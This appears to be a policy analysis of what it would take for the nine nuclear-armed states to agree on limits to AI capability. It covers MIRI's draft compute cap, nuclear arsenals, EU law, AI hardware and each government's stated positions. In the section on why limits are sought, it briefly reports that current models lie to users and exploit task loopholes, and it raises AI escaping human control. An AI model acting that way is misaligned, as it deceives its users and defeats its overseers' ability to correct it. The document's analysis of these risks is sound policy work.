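# Getting every nuclear-armed state to agree on limits to AI capability

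## The agreement sought and the nine nuclear-armed states

An international agreement on limits to AI capability would be a treaty in which states promise not to build AI above a stated level of capability, or to let companies or anyone else build it on their territory. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but as of December 2026 no agreement among the nuclear-armed states limits AI development. The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of them lead the world in AI and others have little of it, but each can respond to a threat to its survival with nuclear weapons, so the others cannot simply force it to join or comply.

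### Limits on capability and rules on use

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems in existence at a given time. Superintelligence is a hypothetical later stage, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so in an American official document the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot.)

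Capability is hard to write into law because no agreed scale measures it, so drafters tend to limit training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below what was used for models already available in 2025, though people could keep using existing models. They set the limit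 low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because an AI good enough to do AI research might lead quickly to superintelligence.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Algorithms and data improve, so developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year, and a fixed FLOP limit gradually allows stronger systems. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which is harder to police than a data center.

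Diplomats have mostly worked on rules for how AI is used. The closest they have come to agreement is on the principle that a human must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, calls that principle necessary but insufficient. He adds that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would put it into practice. Even if they did, a state could follow the principle fully and still train an AI system of any capability.

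The European Union's AI Act also largely covers what developers release and how people use it. According to the European Commission, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks but may still build the model, and the Act does not cover research before release. The MIRI draft would ban a training run that used a fifth of the Act's threshold.

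### Why some want limits and others oppose them

MIRI's main reason is loss of control. An automated process shapes an AI's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and engineers can neither read a model's goals from those weights nor set those goals by hand. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and argue that humans might be unable to correct a far more capable system with similar faults. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which remain tools until a person decides to use them. The evidence on how likely loss of control is consists largely of opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad result,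 such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The respondents had no past cases against which to calibrate their estimates.

Governments may worry more that a rival will be first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other states, including their nuclear deterrents. A state that saw a rival nearing such a lead would have a motive to strike early. Misuse is a further concern, since capable models could help small groups mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

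These worries do not all support the same policy. Someone who fears loss of control has a reason to stop every country's project, including their own, while someone who fears a rival's lead wants the rival stopped and may well want to speed up at home. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that no state gains from a machine that escapes control, but that AI brings real benefits and states do not want to fall behind.

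Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also see some ways it could assist authoritarian rule, though fewer than on the present course. Distrust makes all these drawbacks worse, because a government that stops while its rival secretly continues would bear them without any benefit.

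They answer that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support it. That holds if the 10% estimate is roughly right and the treaty would lower the risk. A critic who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or who expects widespread cheating, can accept the same list of drawbacks and reasonably oppose the treaty.

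### The nine arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard public estimates of nuclear forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of its yearbook, gives the following figures for January 2026. The military stockpile counts the warheads a state could use, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First nuclear test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total |
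|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | none or very few | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | none or very few | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | not available | none or very few | 90 | 90 |
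| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

All of these are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the two countries' exchange of official data under it ended too. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records that France did the same in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron also ordered an increase. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea may have enough fissile material for 90 warheads or more, and the figure of 60 is a guess at how many it has assembled.

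The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France as nuclear-armed states. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, known as the P5. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, while North Korea joined in 1985 and withdrew in 2003 (The Progressive, *Draw a Red Line Against AI in Nuclear War*, 2025).

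The United States and Russia hold about 83% of the usable warheads, but the proportions matter less for an AI agreement than one might expect. Kimball judges that each of the nine states has more than enough to meet its own idea of deterrence. Having an arsenal does not determine when a state would use it. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and according to SIPRI both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Retaliation among these states is therefore always possible but not automatic.

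### Why France and the European Union must agree separately

The European Union has no nuclear weapons of its own, and France has been its only nuclear-armed member since Britain left. In March 2026 Macron offered to station French nuclear-armed aircraft temporarily in allied countries, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that France would not share decision-making. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) likewise describes a policy under which France keeps command and control.

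European law divides AI in a similar way. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Recital 24*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The Act therefore applies to a French company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, but not to a model that the French armed forces built purely for defence.

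A convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-state body separate from the EU, shows how the division works. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the convention on behalf of the EU. Only the Union joins, because the subject matter overlaps so heavily with existing EU rules, but agreements the Union concludes also bind its member states. The convention excludes activities that protect national security, and the decision instructs the Commission to take no position on them at the parties' meetings. Once in force, the convention will apply to civil AI in France but not to French military AI.

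A limit on capability would have to cover both commercial and military AI. Lawyers call an agreement "mixed" when it falls partly within the EU's powers and partly within those of its member states. EUR-Lex's *Ratification process* explains that such an agreement needs approval both at EU level and by the member states. A cap on training compute would probably take this form, although the Council has left future AI agreements to a case-by-case assessment. France could instead sign a separate security treaty. Either way, the EU's consent to a rule on commercial AI would not commit the French military, and France could not change the EU's market rules by signing alone.

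### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Once negotiators have settled a text, a government signs it to show approval, but in most cases signing does not yet bind the state to carry it out. The state accepts the obligations by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The obligations apply only once the treaty enters into force, which happens when enough parties have ratified it to satisfy a condition in the text.

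A treaty can take years to move from signature to entry into force. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU all signed the Council of Europe convention on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It was therefore still not in force after two years, and Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it. The convention leaves out national security and does not limit AI capability. A treaty that covered national security and limited capability would be unlikely to take effect any faster, unless a crisis hurried governments along.

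States can also leave the agreement, as North Korea left the NPT. To guard against this, the MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to cooperate while the others made sure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government that had already decided to leave might refuse to cooperate.

### The problem in December 2026

Existing diplomacy has not come close to a limit on AI development. Exchanges between the United States and China concern narrower matters such as incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as covering only UN reform, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and the undesirability of nuclear war. Trump said that he and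 Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with what they had signed up to.

An agreement would have to satisfy nine states that have no authority above them and can each retaliate against the others. Each state has a minimum acceptable capability, the lowest limit on its own AI that it would accept. Each also has a retaliation threshold, the level of AI capability in a rival at which it would respond with sabotage, force or other serious measures. A common limit must be no lower than any state's minimum and must stay below every state's retaliation threshold. Outsiders can only estimate these levels, because governments have an incentive to overstate what they need and understate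 what they would tolerate, and some may not have worked out what theirs are.

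## Deciding which states must take part

Before negotiators can estimate any state's minimum acceptable capability or retaliation threshold, they have to decide which states to assess. Three questions help to sort the nine nuclear-armed states. The first is whether a state can build frontier AI itself, because an agreement that leaves out such a state fails at once. The second is whether it can disrupt another state's AI programme by hacking, sabotage or force. A state that can do so can wreck an agreement, or help enforce one, without any advanced AI of its own. The third is whether it can withstand pressure to comply. Sanctions and threats will not make such a state agree, so the others must win its consent.

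### Who can build frontier AI

Only the United States and China can clearly build frontier AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI in those two countries, although that figure comes from a mid-2025 analysis. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that they also account for nearly all the estimated compute behind the frontier models in one large database.

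The United States has a large lead over China in AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000, and Stargate Abilene in Texas has 1,019,000. One of China's largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), has 81,000 and should reach 104,000 by late December. Colossus 2 is about 18 times as large as that site is now. China's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, a component of every advanced AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

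The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller, with estimates from three to nine months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports a calculation by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg analysis of a single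 benchmark, but a difference in scores is hard to convert into months. The estimates use different models, tests and dates, so they do not show a trend, but they all imply that either country would probably lose any lead it had if it paused alone for a year.

Russia is further behind. In Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026), German Gref, head of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat model, says that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about half a year and that Chinese models trail American ones by the same. That would put Russia a year behind the United States, though Gref has reasons to flatter his bank's product. Russia's position in hardware looks worse. Sanctions have cut it off from Nvidia's advanced chips, its supercomputers run on outdated ones, and it makes no advanced chips itself, according to a Reuters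 report translated in Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* adds that Russian industry hopes by 2030 to reach a manufacturing standard roughly 25 years behind the best, and that Sberbank would have to wait behind Chinese technology companies for Huawei's chips.

Britain, France, India and Israel could all train substantial models, and a South Korean project gives an idea of the scale. According to CNAS, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each unit of text and was trained on about 10 trillion units. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per unit, the training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below the frontier but twice the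 limit in the MIRI draft.

A government with money and access to American chips could repeat this. France has a head start in Mistral, whose models other governments already use as a base for their own. It also stands to gain from EU plans for 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, followed by five larger sites with at least 100,000 each, according to the European think tank interface. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but an American company owns it. In March, India's Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes in a survey of new designs. Israel has the engineers and the access to chips, so it could probably manage a training run on the Korean scale. Pakistan and North Korea have no publicly known model of this kind.

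A stricter limit therefore needs more states to sign, because more of them are able to build models that exceed it. If the agreement stopped only models beyond today's frontier, the United States and China would be almost the only states able to build them for now. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, several other nuclear-armed states and a number of states without nuclear weapons would also count. CNAS counts 21 government-backed projects to train models from scratch below the frontier, more than double the number at the end of 2024, though many of them may be smaller than the Korean one.

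### What downloadable models change

A state can have a capable model without building one, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Russian firms are quickly adopting Chinese models, partly because they can run them on Russian infrastructure. Bloomberg, as summarised in Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), expects Russia to rely on Chinese and Western open models because it is unlikely to build frontier models itself.

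Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower on the index that Mozilla used. The hardware requirement would stop most companies but hardly any governments, since 64 chips is about 4% of what the Korean project used.

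Downloadable models narrow the gap in the AI that states can use much more than the gap in what they can build. Pakistan could run a Chinese model tomorrow and still have no means of training its successor. If the United States and China, the two leading countries, stopped training stronger models, other states could download only what developers had already published. They could still modify those models, and a model good enough to do AI research might help its owner build a better one. No treaty can recall published weights, so each month of delay in reaching an agreement gives outsiders a stronger starting point.

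### Who can disrupt, and who can resist

Large data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI locates them from commercial satellite images, so any of the nine governments can do the same. Reaching them with missiles is harder, since Pakistan's can hit India but not Tennessee. Hackers can work from anywhere, and downloadable models help them, though these models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well below the best closed models.

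An attack that disrupts a programme may not stop it. If a saboteur disabled Colossus 2, the United States would still have at least four sites with more than 750,000 H100-equivalents each. Several nuclear-armed states could delay an American project by weeks or months, but far fewer could end one.

Outside pressure on states has a mixed record. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, offers North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that defies a norm against a dangerous technology. Most of the world imposed severe sanctions, but North Korea kept its bombs. Sanctions have not made Russia give up its war in Ukraine either, but they have left its AI industry badly short of chips. Pressure can evidently limit what a state can build even when it doesn't change what the state wants. That matters for AI because the best chips come from so few suppliers.

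The table applies the three questions to each state. The entries on disruption and pressure are judgements based on each state's forces, alliances and past conduct, since nobody has measured either.

| State | Can it build frontier AI? | Can it disrupt a rival's programme? | Can it withstand pressure to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes. Largest site: 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | Yes, by hacking, force or cutting off chips | Yes |
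| China | Yes, three to nine months behind. One of its largest sites: 81,000 | Yes, by hacking or force | Largely, though it is short of advanced chips and memory |
| Russia | No. About a year behind by Gref's estimate, with few modern chips | Yes, by hacking or force | Yes. Sanctions limit its AI without changing its policy |
| United Kingdom | Not alone. Its leading laboratory is American-owned | Yes, by hacking or force | Partly. It relies on American technology and the alliance |
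| France | Below the frontier, through Mistral | Yes, by hacking or force | Partly. Its deterrent is independent but its AI chips are American |
| India | Below the frontier. Sarvam's model has 105 billion parameters | Yes, within Asia | Largely. It kept its weapons despite sanctions after its 1998 tests |
| Israel | Probably only below the frontier | Yes. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 | Partly. It relies on American arms and support |
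| Pakistan | No publicly known capacity | Mainly against India | Partly. It needs foreign loans, but kept its weapons under sanctions |
| North Korea | No publicly known capacity | Yes, mainly by hacking | Yes. It built its arsenal under sanctions |

Only the United States and China get a yes or something close to it in every column. Russia and North Korea are less likely than Britain and France to build frontier AI, but other states have less influence over them.

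### Every state or a small core

The argument for universal membership starts from the risk of losing control of AI, since a single careless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. The MIRI team adds that partial membership could make matters worse, because cautious states would slow down while reckless ones kept going. Companies could move banned research to a non-member country. Researchers could move too, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this work, so a few departures would matter. Members would have to watch every outsider, and firms facing cheaper competitors abroad would lobby their governments against joining.

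A non-member that caught up could also break the agreement by giving members a reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a party might lawfully leave a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed, and thinks that a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would likely qualify. Members might have little warning, since the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, according to Finke.

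The argument for a small core is that two governments control most of what the agreement would need to control. Each further party could refuse to sign or hold out for concessions, and could later block changes to the text. The text would need frequent changes because the limit on compute would have to fall as algorithms improve. Outsiders would have trouble getting chips. The MIRI team points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stock outside the agreement would shrink if members controlled production.

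Which argument is stronger depends mainly on how long outsiders would need to reach a dangerous level. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up, though they admit that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence. They also cite a finding that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in two years the machines that trained the Korean model could do what would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. Progress would probably slow if the two countries with most of the frontier developers stopped publishing new methods, but it would continue. A core of two therefore looks sufficient for a year or two and increasingly risky after that.

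A government that mainly fears a rival's lead can accept an agreement among a small core of states for longer than one that fears losing control of AI, because no state outside the core is close to the frontier of AI development. If the fear is loss of control, a late project could be as dangerous as an early one.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is meant for every country, but the United States and China lead it and are the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other powerful states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties needed for a change small so that the rules can keep up with the technology, and they expect that the two leaders together could attract or pressure nearly everyone else into joining. This is the most workable of the published designs, but it requires Russia, India and France to accept rules that Washington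 and Beijing could rewrite, which none of the three has a record of doing readily.

Finke assumes instead that the members of NATO and China sign, while weaker states with some ability to develop frontier AI stay outside. That includes four nuclear-armed states and leaves out Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Finke chose this pessimistic case to test how an agreement might end, and thinks members would more likely press every state capable of hosting frontier development to sign. It would be flawed as a recruitment plan, because Russia regards NATO as its main adversary and could easily turn down an invitation from that group.

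A simpler division separates superpowers from middle powers. The United States and China could each hope to win a race to superintelligence. A middle power could neither win the race nor stop it alone, and might have little choice but to ally with one of the two and hope for the best. This division reflects economic weight well, but it groups Russia with Canada, even though Russia could destroy most American and Chinese data centers within an hour if it were willing to accept the retaliation.

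### Whether nuclear weapons are the right criterion

Some of the states that matter most to a limit on AI have no nuclear weapons. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the processors' finest features. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals and tools used in chipmaking. The MIRI team names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary participants, and argues that if China, the United States and their close allies took part, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI chips.

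The Netherlands has more influence over AI than Pakistan does. The Dutch government could undermine the whole scheme by refusing to restrict ASML's exports, whereas a Pakistani refusal to take part would at present have almost no effect on who can train which models. South Korea can both supply memory chips and train large models. Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed AI investment that CNAS could find.

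Nuclear weapons matter once a state has refused to take part. The United States and the rest of the EU could put pressure on the Netherlands without anyone fearing a war, but if Russia refused and began a prohibited project, an attack on its data centers could end in a nuclear exchange. Negotiators therefore need a list of suppliers to see whose help makes a limit enforceable, and a list of nuclear-armed states to see where enforcement by force may be too dangerous to try. Only the United States and China are near the top of both.

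China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not sign a treaty that treated the island as a state, so negotiators would have to cover TSMC some other way, perhaps through parallel export rules or a separate arrangement with Taipei. The suppliers may also matter less as China builds up its own production of chips and memory, so a core agreement that depends on their cooperation would be easier to enforce in 2027 than in 2030.

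### What a small core would still need from the others

If the United States and China agreed on a limit and the chip suppliers cooperated, the other seven nuclear-armed states would not all have to join at once. This core group would still need something from each of them.

The most demanding request is restraint, a promise not to train AI above the limit. Britain, France, India and Israel would have to make this promise if the limit were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, because each could probably exceed that with chips it can buy. Russia would give up little by promising while it lacks modern chips, which is a reason to ask early. Pakistan and North Korea do not have the ability to train above the limit, so the promise would not require them to change anything they do now.

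A smaller request is that a state refuse to rent computing power to banned projects or shelter the people who run them. Chinese developers have already trained models on chips in other Asian countries. When the United States tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, the region was left with spare capacity, and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly postponed new models. So a chip supplier can stop such rentals when the host country depends on its chips. But those renting out the chips had commercial motives. A hostile government that wanted to shelter a project, and had smuggled or stockpiled chips, would be harder to stop.

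Article I of the MIRI draft requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against AI development outside the agreement. At a minimum, the core states could ask states that will not sign to promise not to impede those measures. This promise would matter most from Russia, Britain and France, since each can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. North Korea has no veto, but it could sell stolen chips or model weights to anyone evading the limits, and a promise not to do so would be hard to check.

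## Finding out what each government would accept

No nuclear-armed state is known to have said, precisely enough for a treaty, what minimum level of AI capability it would accept or at what point it would retaliate. Governments that have addressed limits on AI development have mostly rejected them or not said where the limit should be. Any estimate of their positions therefore has to come from speeches, laws, votes, spending and conduct.

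### How to infer a limit from the public record

A statement limits AI development only if a government that honoured it would have to cancel some training run. A cap on training compute would have this effect, but a promise that humans will make every nuclear launch decision would not. The common statement that AI must stay "under human control" would rule out training a system that nobody could control, but only once governments had agreed on how to recognise such a system.

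Laws, votes and budgets are better evidence of what a government would accept than speeches are, because they require the government to give something up. A position that a head of state repeats for months is better evidence than a single answer from a spokesperson. Calls for restraint from a country that is behind in AI are weak evidence, since that country would gain if the leading countries slowed down.

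A state's spending is a rough guide to the lowest limit it would accept. A government that pays for models of a certain strength would probably refuse a lower limit unless it got something in return. Restraint is the best available clue to a state's retaliation threshold. If a state knows what a rival has built and has not responded with sabotage or force, its threshold is probably above that level. This inference fails if the state has retaliated in secret, lacks the means to retaliate, or does not know how strong the rival's unreleased models are.

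### The United States

President Trump has repeatedly rejected international limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). That statement alone might leave room for a limit negotiated among a few governments. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, left less room for that the next day when he told the Security Council that American precautions meant there was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

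The administration's position has been steady. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI in February. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", meaning AI in general, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. However, MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes Kratsios urging other countries to legislate for their own people. Matching national laws would avoid the objection to a global regulator, but the administration would still oppose slowing down at home.

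Trump's stated reason is the race with China. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes his post "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and his promise to keep the United States ahead. Taken literally, this means he wants a lead at any level of capability. A common limit would eventually erase that lead, because China could catch up to the limit and the United States could not go past it. An American government that insisted on staying ahead could not accept equal limits, though it could if it only wanted to be safe from Chinese AI.

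The administration does restrict AI when it sees a security reason. In June it stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the guardrail, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. He evidently meant the rules, since he has never proposed freezing capability. Both the June restriction and those rules concern who may use a model and for what.

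Outside the White House, some AI executives and members of Congress support slowing down. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump and his allies dismissed such concerns as overblown or self-serving. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. Some members want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

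Even if a new president supported limits, the Constitution would still require two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Some Americans who want to slow AI development also do not want equal limits for every country. Amodei, for example, argues that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China.

It is much less clear when the United States would retaliate than that it refuses to be limited. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, while China was behind. If export controls count as serious measures, China crossed the threshold for retaliation long ago. If only sabotage or force counts, the threshold is unclear, because no official has said publicly what level of Chinese AI would provoke either. Trump's talk of winning suggests only that being overtaken would alarm the White House.

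### China

Xi Jinping usually says that AI must always remain under human control. At the White House on 24 September, he applied this to "the development of AI", according to Hindustan Times. Read literally, that covers more than how AI is used. A negotiator could build on that wording by asking Beijing which systems it thinks nobody could control. But in a speech in July, Xi combined a call for secure and controllable AI with a call for all sides to oppose "overstretching" national security, according to Renmin University of China (2026). Chinese officials commonly use that phrase to criticise American controls on technology.

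China's official account of the September talks described the shared task in terms of how AI is used. It said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. That month China also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its classification of AI risks and recommends countermeasures, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Because the framework makes recommendations, it is weaker evidence of what China would accept than a law would be.

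When reporters asked about Amodei's call to slow down, China's foreign ministry replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), wanted "open and inclusive" development and did not say whether China would ever accept a limit. The state-backed Global Times was blunter, calling Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei supports export controls.

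Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan represented the American side, and the talks took place before the models of 2026, so his account may be partial or out of date. Still, it suggests that Beijing might reject a fair proposal because the United States made it.

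China seems to have less to lose from a limit than the United States, judging by China's economic plans and Trump's speeches. The Communist Party's recommendations for the five-year plan for 2026–30, published in October 2025, call for an "AI Plus" drive to spread AI through the economy. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that American companies are chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, while China concentrates on applications in manufacturing, robotics and elsewhere. If that is China's real priority, it could accept a limit near today's frontier with moderate losses, since factories can use models that already exist.

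Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that the priority is sincere. He told the newspaper that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, and that some leading Chinese developers say they may never catch up. On his account, China would build stronger models if it could. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some people in Washington wonder whether the focus on applications hides an AGI programme, though most of the insiders the newspaper consulted believe Beijing's guidance to its companies shows its true intentions. Either way, China has a reason to ask for an end to chip controls as part of any deal, because a limit that left them in place would preserve much of the American lead in hardware.

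China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that every state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That principle is hard to reconcile with a treaty in which other governments approve each large training run.

The best public evidence on China's retaliation threshold comes from its minister of state security, Chen Yixin. In an article of 13 September, Chen named the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats. Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reports his warning that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for large-scale espionage and for attacks on critical infrastructure. Chen called for stronger state supervision, better defences and military competition with countries such as the United States. The Chinese government therefore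 regards these models as dangerous, yet it is not publicly known to have attacked the data centers of the companies that developed them, so the models' abilities are probably below its threshold for doing so.

### Russia

Vladimir Putin told a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 that Russia would keep developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and should avoid "excessive bans", TASS reported. He added that Russia must itself decide the requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of those models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He was speaking mainly about domestic policy, not formally answering a treaty proposal, but a limit written abroad would contradict his position that Russia must set these requirements itself.

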